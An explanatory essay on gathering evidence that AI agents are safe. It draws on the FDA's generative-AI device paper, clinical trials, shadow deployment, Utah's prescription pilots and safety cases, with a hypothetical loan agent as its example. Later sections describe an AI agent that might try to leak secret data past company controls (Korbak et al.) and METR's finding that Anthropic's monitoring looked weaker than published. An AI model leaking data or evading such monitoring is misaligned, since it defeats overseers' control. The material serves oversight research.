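No fixed rule can decide how much a divorce explains about last year's missed payments. If the bank wants its loan agent to make that judgement from the applicant's letter, it has to test the agent's judgement. Testing on old files won't reveal how the agent treats applicants in conversation, but the bank should find errors such as misread payslips before it runs a trial on real applicants. It therefore needs several kinds of evidence, gathered in an order that catches most mistakes before they affect the public. It then has to explain why that evidence supports its claim about the agent.

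### The FDA's sketch

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 describes staged testing for medical devices that use generative AI. Testers of ordinary software try a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA wrote that for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Similarly, no exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so doctors sit exams, practise under supervision and are reassessed later. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach to devices.

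The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring list four levels of independence: offering information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Advice alone can carry little risk, as when a device suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy, or a lot, as when it advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

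The FDA would look at what a device does in practice. According to Innolitics, an instruction is still an instruction when the device adds "talk to your doctor", and testers would follow long conversations to see whether general information gradually turns into instructions. A device that sends everyone to the emergency department would also fail.

On this scale, a loan agent that refuses people without anyone's approval would rank highest for independence and somewhere in the middle for harm. The OCC's framework for bank examiners uses much the same factors. But Covington points out that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each combination would require, or how the scheme fits the three existing device classes.

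### Ten benchmark elements

The manufacturer would begin with benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases that don't involve patients. The FDA proposes ten elements, and each manufacturer would use the ones that suit its product.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Slow reactions, false reassurance, needless alarms |
| Safety | Staying within its task | Whether hidden instructions or a pleading user can lead it astray, and whether it refuses proper requests |
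| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence on disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, impossible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, pressure on users, users who trust it too much |
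| Generalisability | Consistency | Stable answers across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting | Noticing when a tool fails, stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

The manufacturer would have to test the finished product, because a good foundation model can perform badly inside a poor product. It would set the pass marks in advance and use judges who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The judge could itself be a language model, if it is equally independent. Innolitics, which has long argued for using language models as judges, suggests that people mark 1,000 reports and use them to train a model that marks the rest. That would save a great deal of money, but people should keep checking a random sample of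 the model's work.

Many elements also apply to lending. For the loan agent, the last row would include a test in which the document system returns an error. A good agent reports the error instead of concluding that the applicant sent nothing.

Lenz complains that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide what counts as good enough, and argues that they should answer this question before choosing tests. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician. The choice between the two could easily decide whether a product passes.

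### From simulated cases to real patients

The next stage, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, can take five forms. The manufacturer can run the device on real past cases, or run it alongside current care with its output hidden (shadow deployment). It can have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge the device's work on real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start and may assign them to the device at random. No device would need all five, and some would not need a prospective study.

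A study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows how much simulated cases can establish. The system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and they scored 47%.

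This is strong evidence of diagnostic skill. Because physicians took the same test, it also answers the complaint that AI has to meet a stricter standard than doctors do. The choice of comparison matters a lot, since a system that was right on half the hard cases would have beaten the physicians while missing the other half. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice than the journal cases, which were published because they are unusual. But the simulation leaves out some risks of real practice, where patients may forget to mention a medicine or be hurt by an unnecessary biopsy.

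Testing with actors who play patients brings back some of the difficulty of conversation, although the actors have scripts that list the important symptoms. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors describe symptoms by text to Google's system AMIE and to primary care doctors. Across 159 scenarios, specialist physicians rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 criteria.

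Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Language models that received the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group that used its usual sources. Some people left out important details, and others ignored the models' good suggestions. These models are now old, and newer ones may well ask better questions, but a developer who had relied on the 94.9% figure would have greatly overestimated how often users could identify a relevant condition.

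Researchers have also tested generative AI on patients in a randomised trial. A team at Dartmouth built Therabot, a therapy chatbot, from conversations that experts wrote, after versions trained on support forums and therapy transcripts had given unsafe or ineffective answers. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025), 106 adults used Therabot for four weeks while 104 waited for access, and symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression.

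Staff read the conversations during the trial. They stepped in 15 times because a participant might be in danger, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial is therefore good evidence about Therabot under staff supervision, but much weaker evidence about unsupervised use. It also can't show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist, because the control group got no treatment.

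In a larger study, Korom and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for OpenAI, tested an assistant for clinicians at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The tool checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made an estimated 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the share of patients who later reported feeling better did not differ statistically significantly. Testing the software alone could not have revealed that clinicians left many of the most serious warnings unresolved early on, or that they improved after the clinics trained and encouraged them.

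### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the loan agent would receive each new application at the same time as the loan officers. The software would store the agent's decision without showing it to anyone, and the officers would decide as usual. The agent therefore couldn't wrongly refuse anybody, but the bank would learn how it handles this month's applicants and the live software, including missing attachments and slow databases.

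Suppose the agent and the officers disagree on 400 of 5,000 files. A senior officer who can't see which decision came from the agent would need about 100 hours to review them, at 15 minutes each. The senior officer should also review a sample of the files on which the two agreed, because both may have mistaken quarterly income for annual income.

Shadow deployment works much less well for tasks with several exchanges. If the agent would have asked for a bank statement but the officer asked for a tax return, nobody knows how the applicant would have answered the agent. The bank must either stop the comparison there or continue from the officer's choice, which no longer tests the agent's own plan. Even if the agent and the officer chose the same next step 95% of the time, they would agree on all of the first 20 steps in only about a third of the files.

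The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA for examples of cases in which shadow evidence is reliable enough to support a review. A program that examines one image and gives one answer would be a good example, but a chatbot that interviews patients would be a poor one because its questions determine what it learns next. Shadow evidence also can't show whether clinicians would have ignored an output, since the output was hidden from them.

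### Prescriptions in Utah

When an agent first deals with real people, its developer can limit the damage by starting with a few of them under close supervision. Utah is trying this with acne treatment. In October 2026 it authorised a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The pilot will last a year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

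*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician supervision of the AI in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the physician finds no errors, the 3/*n* rule gives an error rate below about 3% after 100 patients and below about 0.6% after 500. A rate below 0.6% is probably good enough for a cream that might irritate the skin. It is much less reassuring when a small group of patients faces a serious risk. Suppose the list included a retinoid, a common type of acne drug that doctors avoid in pregnancy, and 10 of the 500 patients were pregnant. Ten cases without an error would support only an error rate below about 26% for that group.

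The physician may also miss mistakes, since someone who has just approved 99 sensible prescriptions may not look closely at the next one. It would be safer for the physician to choose a treatment based on the patient's photographs and answers before seeing what the AI chose. Some mistakes show up only weeks later, when the cream fails because the rash wasn't acne, so the reviewers also need to follow up with patients.

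The weekly sample is mainly for detecting changes in the agent's error rate. If an update raised the rate to 5%, a sample of 30 would still show no errors about one week in five, but this would happen three weeks in a row only about 1% of the time. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 150 patients would get a wrong prescription in those three weeks. A staged release also needs a rule for returning to an earlier stage, such as requiring advance approval again after two serious errors.

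Utah had already let an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The state doesn't appear to have published error rates from that pilot. In October it added three more pilots, for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). If results from the earlier pilot justified the expansion, Utah should publish them. But they would support Nolla only modestly, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug before a renewal.

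### Less certainty before launch

In the most contested part of its paper, the FDA asks whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for gradual declines in performance. The FDA presented the paper as in line with the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster, so the agency may well be inclined to accept this trade.

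Innolitics argues that monitoring covers the versions patients use, while a study before launch covers one frozen version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Opponents spoke at an FDA advisory meeting on mental health devices in November 2025. Diana Zuckerman, who had earlier studied device recalls, doubted that an understaffed agency could track constantly changing products. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He also feared that companies would use the FDA's authorisation to defend themselves against people they had harmed.

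Suppose a manufacturer promises an error rate of 1%, the true rate is 2%, and the device sees 10,000 patients a week. If clinicians review 200 cases a month, after six months they will have reviewed 1,200 and found about 24 errors instead of the expected 12, which is enough to show that something is wrong. By then the device will have seen 260,000 patients and made about 2,600 more errors than promised. Reviewing 1,200 cases in a shadow deployment before launch would have revealed the problem without harming anyone.

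So the FDA shouldn't let manufacturers postpone gathering evidence that they could have got from shadow testing. Postponement is more reasonable for evidence that only real use can provide, such as what worried patients leave out, provided that clinicians can find mistakes in time to correct them. The FDA is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot. According to MedTech Dive, the pilot lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

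The trade also works only if the monitoring happens. Lenz reports that the FDA has suggested such exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". MedTech Dive also reports that the device industry group AdvaMed has warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements. If the FDA relaxed its demands before launch and then gave in to such objections, patients would lose protection at both stages.

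For now, manufacturers don't have to follow any of this. The FDA states that the paper is not guidance, sets no expectations about evidence in future applications, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The Chamber of Commerce wants tests of specific tasks rather than general "competency", and warns that manufacturers will design products around any sharp boundary between risk categories. Groups representing care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

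*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in early November the FDA still planned to develop a policy. It does not appear to have issued one since. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed only years later.

### From test results to a safety case

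After a manufacturer completes every stage, someone still has to judge what the results show together. Engineers in several dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

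In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) propose the same method for the most advanced AI systems. The developer states a claim and the setting it applies to, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. It should also write down its assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend.

For the loan agent, the main claim might be that it can decide personal loans of up to $10,000 for the next six months, because fewer than 2% of its decisions are wrong and its letters give the real reasons.

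| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| It decides files correctly | At most 12 wrong decisions in 1,000 files from a shadow deployment | Future applicants will resemble these |
| It treats applicants properly | 300 conversations with staff playing applicants, then 500 supervised real ones | Applicants who stop replying do so for reasons of their own |
| Its letters give the real reasons | Tests on altered copies of refused files | The alterations include every factor that matters |
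| The bank will notice if it gets worse | Blind reviews of a weekly sample | The reviewers recognise errors |
| The tested version stays in use | A pinned model and a contract with the vendor | The vendor changes nothing else that affects the output |

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption about applicants who stop replying. Shadow deployment can't test it, and neither can staff who play applicants, because they are paid to finish the conversation. In the bank's records, a person who gives up after the third request for a bank statement looks the same as one who found a better loan. The bank could telephone 200 people whose applications it recorded as withdrawn and ask why they stopped. If 20 of them blamed the agent, the claim would fail, and the bank would have found a problem that its other tests would probably have missed.

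An argument that depends on several reasonable claims can also be weaker than it looks. If each of the five claims had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%. The bank would do better to spend its next $10,000 on the phone calls than on another thousand files.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments for a system's safety into four types. A developer can argue that its system is unable to do serious harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it behaves well even though it could do harm, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The loan agent's case rests mostly on good behaviour, which is hard to show. If the permission system stopped the agent from lending more than $10,000, the bank could argue that the agent is unable to make larger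 loans, which would be far easier to check.

Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, work through an argument that relies on controls outside the agent, using the example of an agent inside an AI company that might try to leak secret data. A team of testers builds models that attempt the theft in a copy of the working environment, and the company measures how often its controls stop them. The argument holds only if the testers' models are at least as good at stealing data as the real agent could be, and if the controls work as well in real use as in the copy. An advantage of this approach is that the company doesn't have to know whether its agent is trustworthy.

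### Who should judge the argument

The developer usually writes the safety case because it knows the system best, but this also lets it choose which evidence to include. Suppose a loan agent gets 4% of files wrong and the bank's staff try it on 50 separate samples of 100 files during development. There is a better than even chance that at least one sample contains no errors. Anyone who sees only that sample would conclude that the error rate is below 3%. The staff may report only that sample because they sincerely believe the earlier ones came from worse versions of the agent.

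In October 2026 METR, which evaluates advanced AI, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

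METR accepted what Clymer and colleagues call an argument from inability. Such arguments stop holding as models improve, so the same report might not support the same conclusion a year later, even if it contained no mistakes.

METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also said it wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk, so an outside review like this one isn't a guarantee.

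Outside reviewers can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. In relying on its record, they made the same mistake as the manager who wanted to let the loan agent handle larger loans after six months without an upheld complaint.

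As well as being formally independent, reviewers should choose which files to test, see every test the developer ran, including those that went badly, and be able to run their own. At the 2025 advisory meeting, two speakers from MIT asked the FDA to make companies give outside researchers direct access to their models for this purpose. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether independent organisations could maintain test data and carry out part of the assessment. Keeping the test cases secret would also stop developers from training on the answers, a known weakness of public benchmarks.

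Paying the reviewers is harder to arrange, because a reviewer whom the bank hires, and could decline to hire next year, has a reason to please the bank. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every bank that uses such agents and assign the reviewers itself. It could also pay one person on each team to write the strongest case against approval, and require the bank to answer in writing before the agent can refuse any applicants.
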